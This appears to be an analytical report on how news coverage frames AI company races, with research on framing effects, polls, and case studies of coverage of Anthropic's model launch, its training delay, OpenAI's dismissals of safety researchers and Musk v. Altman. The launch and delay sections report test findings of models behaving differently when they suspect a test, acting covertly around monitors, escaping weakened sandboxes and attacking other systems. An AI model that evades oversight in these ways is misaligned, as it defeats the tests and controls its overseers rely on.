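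### How much carries over to AI news

Researchers have tested some messages about AI races directly, but there are more political experiments, and they use whole news stories. Of the effects in those experiments, the loss of substantive knowledge most plausibly carries over to AI news, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to elections. A reader who learns that a new model has taken the lead in coding may not learn that it sometimes deletes files without permission, either because the writer left that out or because the ranking was more memorable.

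The loss could be smaller than in politics, because a benchmark score gives at least some information about what a model can do, while a poll gives none about a candidate's tax plan. It could also be larger, since many readers know less about AI than about the main political parties. The results on political knowledge conflict, so they can't reliably show which guess is right.

The findings on cynicism are harder to apply to AI companies. People expect a company to want customers and profits, so a story that attributes those motives to Google may not lower anyone's opinion of it. The effect might be greater for a company that presents itself as unusually careful, such as Anthropic, because readers would have more trust to lose. The result from the 21 countries fits this idea if strategy news had more effect where people expected better of their politicians, but that explanation is itself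 a guess.

If contest stories make readers more cynical about AI companies, they might trust the companies less to police themselves and want more regulation. That would weaken the charge that contest coverage discourages caution. *The effects of strategic news on political cynicism and vote choice* (Elenbaas and de Vreese, 2008) offers a loose parallel in a survey of 720 young voters around a referendum on European integration. Those who saw more strategy coverage were more cynical, and the more cynical were more likely to vote No. They seem to have expressed their distrust by opposing the proposal, although people who already disliked it may have become cynical for that reason.

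But cynicism could also weaken support for caution. Readers who think every company acts to gain an advantage may dismiss a real safety delay as a publicity stunt, so the company would gain less from delaying. Those who are equally cynical about legislators may not want them to regulate AI. The political experiments cannot show which of these reactions would be strongest, because they did not measure anything similar.

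The finding on participation has no close counterpart in AI news, and these experiments did not separately test investors, recruits and officials, the groups that matter most to the critics' argument. Westwood and colleagues do describe an incident involving investors on election night in 2018, when FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly and mistakenly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the House of Representatives on the basis of partial results. Betting odds moved in the same direction, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders could see the partial results too, so the forecast may not have been the only cause, but the incident suggests that a mistaken forecast can move a market within minutes.

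It is also hard to infer the effect of years of coverage from the effect of one story. In the experiments by de Vreese and Elenbaas, the procedure took about half an hour. Adriaansen cites an earlier experiment by de Vreese in which the effects soon disappeared. Suppose that each strategy story raises a reader's cynicism by 0.3 standard deviations, that the reader sees one a week, and that half of the accumulated effect fades before the next. The total increase just after each story would then level off at 0.3/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6 standard deviations. If only a tenth faded each week, it would level off at 3, which is implausibly high. An experiment that measures only the first 0.3 cannot distinguish between these cases. Readers may also get used to such stories.

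Surveys cover longer periods, but their results conflict. The referendum survey linked strategy coverage to cynicism, but Adriaansen found no such link after matching survey answers to news content in an earlier part of *Versatile citizens*. Outside experiments, people also read issue stories and stories that mix the frames, which may offset some of the effect.

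## Experiments and polls on AI: how readers respond to race messages

Studies of messages about AI can be applied to AI coverage with less guesswork than research on elections. They suggest that a news article can change readers' views of AI, at least right after they read it. Race messages seem to have less effect, though researchers have tested only a few, all about the United States and China. In polls, most Americans say they want their country to lead in AI, but they choose safety rules over speed when they have to pick.

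### One sentence or 400 words

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested how much one sentence can change support for AI. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some participants also read that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", some read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", and others read both sentences or neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which gave a support score from 0 to 4.

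Average support was 2.59 after the positive sentence, 2.41 after the negative one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the positive and negative groups was statistically significant, and it was small (d = 0.17). Pictures had no clear effect by themselves but seemed to strengthen the effect of a matching sentence. Support was highest (2.70) when the positive sentence came with pictures of Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) when the negative one came with pictures of menacing AIs from films.

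In May 2024 another team tested mock news articles of just over 400 words in a survey of 3,165 Americans. The team thought the earlier sentences, which had left support for developing AI between 55 and 59 percent, were too short to change many minds. One article described more accurate diagnoses, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other warned of dangers in the same areas, such as that students might stop learning to write.

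On a seven-point scale, support for developing AI was 0.24 points higher among readers of the positive article, and 0.67 points lower among readers of the negative one, than among people who read only a definition of AI. The published text gives the same two figures for a different question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. If the figures are right, the two groups of readers differed by 0.91 points, or 15 percent of the scale's range. In the earlier experiment, the gap between the positive and negative sentences was 4.5 percent of its scale's range.

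The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one did not lower it. If risk content increases support for regulation, a launch story that omits risks could affect readers' support without arguing against regulation. But neither article was about rivalry, and each combined several arguments, so it is impossible to tell which of them had an effect.

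The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The remaining article readers may therefore have been more patient than the control group, which would weaken the comparison between them. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same rule applied to both.

### Whether one danger crowds out another

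Some critics worry that news about human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Each participant read either no headlines or five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, current harms or benefits.

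The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about current harms, which participants thought much more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which pointed towards distraction. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

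Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that learning about one danger of AI doesn't make people forget another. But they did not test stories about who is ahead, which may not mention any danger, so the results don't settle whether the horse-race frame filters out risk. They also measured readers' concern, not how newspapers use their space. An editor with room for one AI story must still choose between extinction, biased hiring software and a new leader on the benchmarks.

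### A race with China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race messages directly, several years before ChatGPT, in an experiment reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. The control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
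- The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both, and their ratings of the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

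The articles mostly had little effect on readers' views. The one about staying ahead did not noticeably increase support for military investment. The exception was the Musk article, which, according to Zhang and Dafoe, reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

The warning about war cannot explain this result by itself, since the Hawking article also contained it. Zhang and Dafoe emphasise that readers of the Musk article were more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives, and they conclude that a warning about an arms race has to explain how each policy hinders the other. That is plausible, but the person quoted or chance may also have played a part. Three articles and two policies make six comparisons. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent.

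The experiment does not show that race talk is harmless, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The study compared different additions to a race message and had no group that read about AI without a race. If the introduction had already made people more competitive, the article about staying ahead would have had less additional effect.

### Speed, safety and first place

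Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and two polls found nearly the same share. In September 2026, 64 percent of 2,140 adults chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow", according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The February figures in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) were 63 and 2 percent. In Pew's poll, 16 percent were not sure, while almost nobody was undecided in AP-NORC's. That difference is reflected mainly in the share who thought the pace was about right, which was 19 percent in Pew's poll and 27 percent in AP-NORC's.

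Polls on national leadership seem to disagree more, but much of the disagreement comes from how pollsters group the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people, who rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. The "crucial" in the headline covers the 72 percent who answered 6 or higher, though 6 is only just above the middle of the scale.

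A year later, *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reported that 43 percent of respondents called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. In RAND's survey, 44 percent answered 9 or 10. The two groups may therefore have felt much the same, although RAND's headline sounds far more enthusiastic than Pew's figures. People can also care about the lead without knowing who has it. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent the United States, and 33 percent were not sure.

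Neither leadership question covered what people would give up to be first. Gallup asked about both leadership and that tradeoff in 2025. It found that 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but only 9 percent wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules for safety and data security. Another 11 percent were unsure, which leaves about 80 percent who preferred to keep the rules. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59 percent (79 + 80 − 100) wanted both the lead and the rules.

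Poll questions can also mention a possible downside of safety rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, though Swartz does not give the percentage. In the firm's survey a year earlier, a majority had supported keeping that lead and slowing China's progress.

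These results count against the idea that race talk has persuaded the public to accept less care, but they don't refute it, because nobody knows how the same people would have answered if they had never heard of a race. People also give up nothing by telling a pollster that safety comes first. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's game often chose Unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, but they were acting as competitors, while poll respondents judge competitors from outside.

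### How wording and sponsors affect the answer

The alternatives a poll offers can change its result by about 20 points. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. In that survey, 57 percent preferred a ban on local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 percent preferred the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with safeguards.

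Support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's varied even more, from 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation to 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could use the first figure to claim that voters want to stop AI development, and a company lobbyist could use the second, from the same survey, to claim that they don't.

Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. The version with the highest support offered an easy choice. Its option for standards included safeguards against biological weapons and against AI evading human control, while its option for no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Only 8 percent chose no regulation. An earlier poll by the institute, which Time reported in 2024, offered a choice between a "careful controlled approach" and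 moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. Because few people like to think of themselves as careless, some may have been responding to the words "careful" and "controlled".

Sponsors matter partly because they choose which questions to ask and which results to emphasise. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition whose members include musicians, actors and writers. The headline compares the popularity of two separate opinions. Someone could strongly support both, so the comparison doesn't show what people would choose if safeguards meant the country lost its lead.

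Polls without an obvious campaign behind them show a similar order of priorities, though less starkly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 80 percent of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This suggests the sponsored polls are right about which concern is more widespread, even if their exact percentages depend on the wording.

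All of these race questions are about countries, and people may feel differently about companies. An American might accept some risk to keep the United States ahead of China without caring whether OpenAI stays ahead of Google. The closest poll result on companies comes from Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), in which 77 percent wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23 percent wanted companies to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes. But the drawback of going slowly in that question is that breakthroughs come later for everyone, whereas a question about the race between companies would include the possibility that a competitor launches first.

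### An experiment on the company race

Nobody appears to have published a test of how readers respond to news of a race between AI companies. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends ways of talking about AI that the institute tested in survey experiments, focus groups and interviews, but none describes a contest. The closest is a message that a handful of powerful companies control the development and use of data in AI, which treats the companies as a group with shared power, regardless of which one leads.

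A direct test would report the same safety delay in different ways. Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 could supply the facts, but many readers already have opinions about Anthropic, so an invented company would be safer. Suppose that Pellworth, the invented company from the coding exercise, postpones a model from December to March. Participants would read one of these openings at random:

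- **Lost rank:** Pellworth has lost first place on two coding benchmarks to Norvane and will have no new model to win it back with until March.
- **Safety decision:** Pellworth will hold back its new model until March while it tests whether the model helps people write malware.
- **Both:** Pellworth will hold back its new model until March while it tests whether the model helps people write malware, which leaves Norvane in first place on two coding benchmarks.

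The rest of the article would be identical, including the length of the delay, the purpose of the tests, what early tests had found, and Norvane's scores, so a difference between the groups would come from emphasis. A separate version without the test findings could measure the effect of leaving facts out.

The researchers should choose one main outcome before collecting any data, such as agreement on a seven-point scale that Pellworth was right to postpone the model. They could also register some secondary outcomes:

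- support for a law requiring such tests before release
- trust in Pellworth
- the number of correct answers to four questions about the tests

The researchers should not ask readers whether Pellworth had fallen behind, because readers could agree just by remembering the article, as they could in the experiments on political cynicism.

If contest coverage makes caution look like losing, readers of the lost-rank version should approve of the delay less than readers of the safety version. If readers of the combined version approved as much as readers of the safety version, reporters could mention the change in rank without doing much harm, provided they put the reason for the delay first. A fourth group that read only the shared facts would show whether the lost-rank opening lowers approval or the safety opening raises it.

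The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

where n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real effect of size d in 80 out of 100 attempts. With d = 0.2, n is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or 392. Three groups would therefore need nearly 1,200 people. If the researchers wanted to compare every pair of groups and divided the 5 percent threshold among the three comparisons, they would need about 520 people in each group.

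An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable target, since it is slightly larger than the 0.17 that Bingaman and colleagues found between opposite sentences and smaller than the average effect of strategy stories on political cynicism. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The positive and negative sentences each moved support by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with no sentence. Detecting that reliably would have taken almost 1,600 people per group, and the groups had fewer than 510, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the sentences had no effect.

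A sample of the general public would still miss the people who matter most to the critics' argument. A study could ask computer science students which of the two companies they would rather join, and ask investors to divide an imaginary $1,000 between the companies. Officials would be harder to study. Even if a researcher recruited 100 legislative aides for each version, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a null result would not rule out a smaller effect on the people who draft the rules.

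## Case comparisons: which risks appear in launch, hiring and courtroom stories

Comparing what a company disclosed about an event with the news stories about it shows which risks reporters pass on. This is possible for Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, because the company published a system card with the models. The headlines of nine launch stories don't mention any safety-test results. But they don't mention who was ahead either, so the horse-race frame is probably not the main reason for the omission.

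### What Anthropic's tests found

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company offers it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The system card covers much more than these safeguards. Mowshowitz's newsletter review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has 37 headings, about half of them on alignment.

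Anthropic ran automated tests of the model's behaviour and read its internal activity to check whether it thought it was being tested. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence what it did, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. This affects how far to trust the other findings, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in tests than it is in use. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

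Mythos 5.2 was also better than earlier Claude models at acting covertly in several tests, especially when a monitor could not see its reasoning, though it still performed poorly in absolute terms. But when Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, the closed environment where it tests a model, Mythos 5.2 tried to escape in about 3.1 percent of scenarios, down from 21 percent for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper of its two biology thresholds. In the card for the previous version, Anthropic defined the lower threshold as meaningfully helping someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model reaches the upper one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated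 that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

Mowshowitz agreed with the biology decision, but wanted Anthropic to explain what result would have crossed the threshold. He disagreed with the company's decision that the model had not crossed another threshold, which he discusses in connection with AI speeding up AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic go about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times as fast.

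### What nine launch stories led with

Nine stories found through a web search illustrate how reporters handled this material, but they are not a random sample and can't show how common any omission was. They come from general news outlets, a business section and technology sites. Two are copies of one wire story, *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut* (2026), which ran on the site of the South African broadcaster eNCA and in the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle.

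The wire story's headline and first sentence connect the models to Anthropic's coming sale of shares. On the business pages of Gulf News, Pereira, in *Anthropic cuts prices as Fable, Mythos 5.2 go live*, led with the price. Most of the other headlines are about what the models can do:

- Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 For Advanced Coding* also mentions cybersecurity in its full headline.
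- Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, wrote for the business technology site SiliconANGLE.
- Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, wrote for Android Authority and put the lower price in the headline too.
- TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* adds that the model has built an operating system.
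- Ubergizmo's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.2 And Mythos 5.2 To Accelerate Tech Tasks* (2026) promises faster technical work.

The ninth, Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), is a short introduction followed by a long excerpt from TechCrunch's launch story. TechCrunch's own headline may have been an exception to the pattern, since the story's URL includes the words "amid RSI concerns". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models train AI models on their own.

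The two stories that report test findings chose almost entirely different ones:

| Finding or judgment | Gangwar | TechCrunch, as excerpted by Slashdot |
|---|---|---|
| The models suspect more often that they are being tested | Not mentioned | First paragraph |
| Mythos is better at acting covertly | Not mentioned | Second paragraph |
| Mythos tries to escape a weakened sandbox less often | Fifth of six paragraphs | Not mentioned |
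| The models mislead users less | Fifth of six paragraphs | Not mentioned |
| Results of the biology tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic | Not mentioned | First paragraph, from METR's report |

All the test findings in Gangwar's story are improvements. Gangwar calls the fall in escape attempts "great news" but does not mention that the models had become more suspicious of tests. If Mythos tried to escape less often partly because it recognised the test, the fall would be less encouraging. The 43 percent figure comes from other tests, so it cannot show whether this happened, but readers need it to judge the improvement.

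Anthropic also disclosed the suspicion in its launch announcement, so the system card's length doesn't explain the omission. The announcement's order may explain why Gangwar put the safety findings near the end. It covers performance, science and engineering, safety, and then availability, and Gangwar's story follows nearly the same order. A reporter who summarises a post like this from top to bottom will put safety near the end even if they never think about the race.

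TechCrunch instead began with METR's report and quoted the system card on launch day, about eight hours before Gangwar's story appeared, so a reporter could find the less flattering results under deadline. But TechCrunch overstated one of them, writing that, according to Anthropic, Mythos cannot act covertly against its user. In the passage it quoted from the card, Anthropic claims only that low scores support arguments that rely on detecting harmful actions in high-stakes situations.

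### Safeguards are easier to report than test results

Other reporters covered safety mainly as a difference between two products. The wire story explains in its third and fourth paragraphs that Fable blocks most cybersecurity and biology tasks and that only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Deutscher describes the same safeguards and reports that Fable is 55 percent less likely than its predecessor to block a harmless request. That figure is useful to customers, but it does not measure how often Fable answers a harmful request.

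Under the codebook proposed earlier for the company contest, one fact about a safeguard is enough for a story to count as having safety content. The wire story, Deutscher, Gangwar and TechCrunch would all qualify, although only Gangwar and TechCrunch report the results of tests of the model's own conduct. Researchers would do better to code safeguards and test results separately. Otherwise a study could find plenty of safety content in launch stories when most of it explained who was allowed to buy which version.

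Under the codebook, little of the coverage in this small group would count as horse-race coverage either. Gangwar compares companies by score, giving Fable 49.1 percent on a coding benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8, but the story is mostly about what the models do and cost, so its dominant frame is the issue frame. Mowshowitz opens with a claim about rank, introducing "the world's most powerful model", and then spends most of a very long post on safety tests. In these examples, contest language is a poor guide to how much a reader will learn about risk.

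This was one launch by one company, and coverage of others could differ. Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave business reporters an obvious angle that did not depend on a competitor. To see what happens when the horse-race frame dominates, it would be better to study a launch that took first place from a rival the day after the rival had claimed it.

### One company's troubles and everyone's risks

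The horse-race frame may filter out only the risks that all the companies share, while reporters still cover those that threaten one company's rank, money or reputation. Pejic treated the encryption finding as a reason for Anthropic's shares to rise, which would fit this pattern.

Gangwar's story fits this pattern too. Gangwar opens by recalling that government directives had taken earlier versions off the market and that the models had gone "rogue in testing", both problems in Anthropic's own record. The opening omits models' suspicion that they are being tested, which cheema describes as increasing in frontier models generally. TechCrunch, by contrast, began with the possibility that AI could take over the work of improving AI, which would matter whichever company got there first, and then reported the problem with testing.

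The two kinds of risk are also hard to separate, because a shared risk usually gets into the news through one company's model. METR measured research at Anthropic, so its estimate is both a fact about Anthropic and evidence about where the industry is going. A researcher classifying the story would have to decide whether the reporter had applied the estimate to the industry or only to Anthropic.

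A launch story is also only part of an outlet's coverage. Gangwar links to two earlier Android Authority stories, one about the government's suspension of the previous models and another about Claude hacking three real companies. Regular readers could have learned a good deal about these dangers, which the launch story covers in a few words. The same applies to business pages such as those where Pereira's story ran, which exist to report prices and share sales.

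### When researchers leave

Reporters can cover a researcher's departure as a gain or loss in the competition between companies, or as part of a dispute over safety. Coverage of Meta's recruitment in 2025 was mostly about the money on offer and which company was gaining. In October 2026, the Associated Press covered a dispute over safety in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

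OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

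OpenAI and Korbak may partly be describing the same conduct, which OpenAI calls a breach of its information policies and Korbak calls ordinary work with an evaluator. An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed to decide between them.

A reporter covering the same event as a talent story could have written, accurately, that OpenAI had lost three safety researchers, asked which competitor would hire them, and never mentioned METR. But what employees may tell an evaluator affects more than OpenAI. Anthropic cited METR's testing to support its risk assessment for Fable 5.1, and TechCrunch opened its story about Fable 5.2 with METR's findings. If employees at any of these companies become afraid to talk to evaluators, the public will have less reason to rely on such reports.

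The dismissals embarrassed OpenAI, so the story is consistent with the idea that reporters favour risks to a company's reputation. But it also shows that a story about reputation can inform readers about a wider risk. The dismissals gave reporters an event with a date, which a gradual change in how freely staff speak to evaluators would not have done.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later sued the company and Sam Altman, arguing that they had abandoned its original mission. By the time the case went to trial in 2026, Musk also controlled a competitor, xAI. In Truthout that June, Andy Lee Roth, who had earlier written with Shealeigh Voitl about race language in AI news, criticised the press for covering the trial as a contest between elites.

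Contest language is weaker evidence of a distorting frame in a courtroom story than in a launch story. A trial has opposing sides and ends in a decision, so a reporter who describes a lawyer's good day is not imposing a race on events. German television research offers a more useful test, which is whether a report treats a dispute as a strategic game or as substantive contestation. A strategic-game report would focus on which of two rich men came across better on the witness stand, while a substantive one would explain what each side thought OpenAI owed the public, what its nonprofit could still control, and what the court had the power to change.

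Roth's criticism therefore applies best to stories that cover the personalities instead of the legal dispute, and less well to those that use the personalities to explain it, since the dispute was itself about how OpenAI should be governed. Even a full account of the legal argument could leave out people who would be affected by OpenAI's decisions but weren't represented in court. A faithful trial report might also include little about safety because the court had to rule on specific legal claims.

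Rivalry can help reporters in such a case. A competitor has a reason to look for another company's broken promises, and a lawsuit lets it demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Outside court, researchers at Cohere similarly helped expose the private testing on Chatbot Arena. But reporters have to check what a rival alleges, and a rival will tend to stay quiet about faults it shares.

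## Case reports: how delays and slowdowns were covered

Critics say reporters present caution as falling behind, and stories about companies that slowed down are the most direct test of that claim. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Most reporters presented the delay as a safety measure, and hardly any as a loss. Coverage of Google in early 2023 fits the critics' claim much better.

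### What Anthropic delayed and what it continued

Amodei announced the delay in a long essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed laws for the whole industry. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Companies then train the model further and test it before release.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei's passage about the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It planned to use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Amodei wrote that no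 safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic kept selling its current models during the delay, which did not apply to all its research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) pointed out. The company was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

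Amodei described the delay as a setback in a race, writing that six weeks was "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reporter who repeats this is passing on the company's own claim.

### Eight stories about the delay

ABC News carried an Associated Press story with a headline saying that Anthropic delayed training "over safety concerns". The second paragraph explains that the company had not found anything alarming, but someone who read only the headline might think it had. Near the end, the story reports Amodei's view of the cost and attributes it to him.

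Fortune gave its story two headlines. The page title, which appears in search results, begins *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* and continues "but its shares jump on the news" (Nolan, 2026). The "but" makes sense only if readers expect a delay to hurt the share price. In the headline above the article, Fortune explains that the pause is meant to improve safety and security.

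Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks in the subheading whether anyone else will do the same. The Android Authority story opens with companies "racing" to release better models, then describes models that broke out of test environments and attacked other systems. The codebook proposed earlier would count "racing" as winner language, but Gangwar uses the race to explain a danger and doesn't rank the companies.

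Several other outlets paired the delay with Amodei's proposals for regulation. Axios did so in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), as did TechCrunch in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The technology site GCN ran a plain account, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, led with the proposed laws. Terry wrote that Amodei "touted" Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of them.

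The table records how each story presents the delay in its headline and opening.

| Story | What Anthropic delayed, according to the headline | Loss | Safety measure | Public-relations move | Market event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, on ABC News | Training | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nolan, page title | Release | Implied | No | No | Yes |
| Nolan, headline on the article | "Its next AI model" | No | Yes | No | No |
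| Gangwar | "Its next Claude model" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lotz | Training | No | Yes | No | No |
| TechCrunch, on Slashdot | "Its next AI model" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rojas | Pretraining | No | Yes | No | No |
| EconoTimes | Pretraining | No | Yes | No | No |
| Terry | Headline is about regulation | No | No | Partly | No |

None of the eight stories describes Anthropic as falling behind in its headline or opening, and only Fortune's page title implies that a delay would normally hurt a company. This counts against the charge that reporters present delays as losses, though eight stories are too few to estimate how often they do. The tracking site behind Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* had found 27 articles and posts about the delay by the next day.

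It was also an easy case for the company. Anthropic announced the delay itself and gave a safety reason, so reporters had that explanation from the start. It had launched Fable and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, and postponing a model that did not yet exist could not lower its rank on any benchmark table that day. A harder test would be a company holding back a finished model while a rival launched one.

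### Training and release

Three of the headlines in the table do not make clear whether Anthropic had delayed training a model or releasing one, and Fortune's page title refers to release. Nolan also writes in the first sentence that Anthropic was slowing the model's "release", but in the second that it had pushed back training.

The difference between holding back a finished model and starting training later affects how readers judge both the danger and the commercial cost. When a company holds back a finished model, readers may reasonably suspect that tests found a serious fault, and customers have to wait for a product that already exists. When it starts training later, there is no finished model that could be faulty, any commercial loss comes months afterwards, and the company might make up some of the time in later stages.

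The decision Amodei announced was about training, although a later start to training will probably mean a later release as well. The more precise headlines were hardly longer, since Lotz needed only the words "training delay" to make this distinction.

### How investors and recruits responded

In its page title, Fortune attributes the rise in Anthropic's shares to the delay. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan, and closed 15.9 percent higher. Parekh likewise wrote that they had risen "on the news", citing a Reuters report.

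Other reports suggest different causes. *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, explained an early rise of 8.85 percent in Anthropic's share price without mentioning the delay. It cited rumours that November revenue had beaten expectations and an analyst's forecast that annualized revenue would grow about 10 percent that month. Rumours about the company's encryption research had spread over the weekend, and Pejic gave that research and Anthropic's inclusion in a stock index as reasons for the week's rise.

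The shares had also started rising before the announcement. They gained almost 11 percent the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The price rose from about $83 to $106.45 over the two trading days, and more than a third of that gain came before Amodei published the essay.

To estimate how a piece of news affected a share price, economists usually subtract the rise they would have expected from the market as a whole. *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent that Monday. If Anthropic's shares would otherwise have moved with the index, that leaves about 14.4 percentage points of their 15.86 percent rise unexplained. But that remainder reflects everything investors learned or guessed about Anthropic that day, and the shares had traded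 on only six earlier days, too few to show how much they normally move.

The rise in the share price therefore cannot show that investors welcomed the delay. It is some evidence that investors don't reliably punish delays, although the shares might have risen further without this one.

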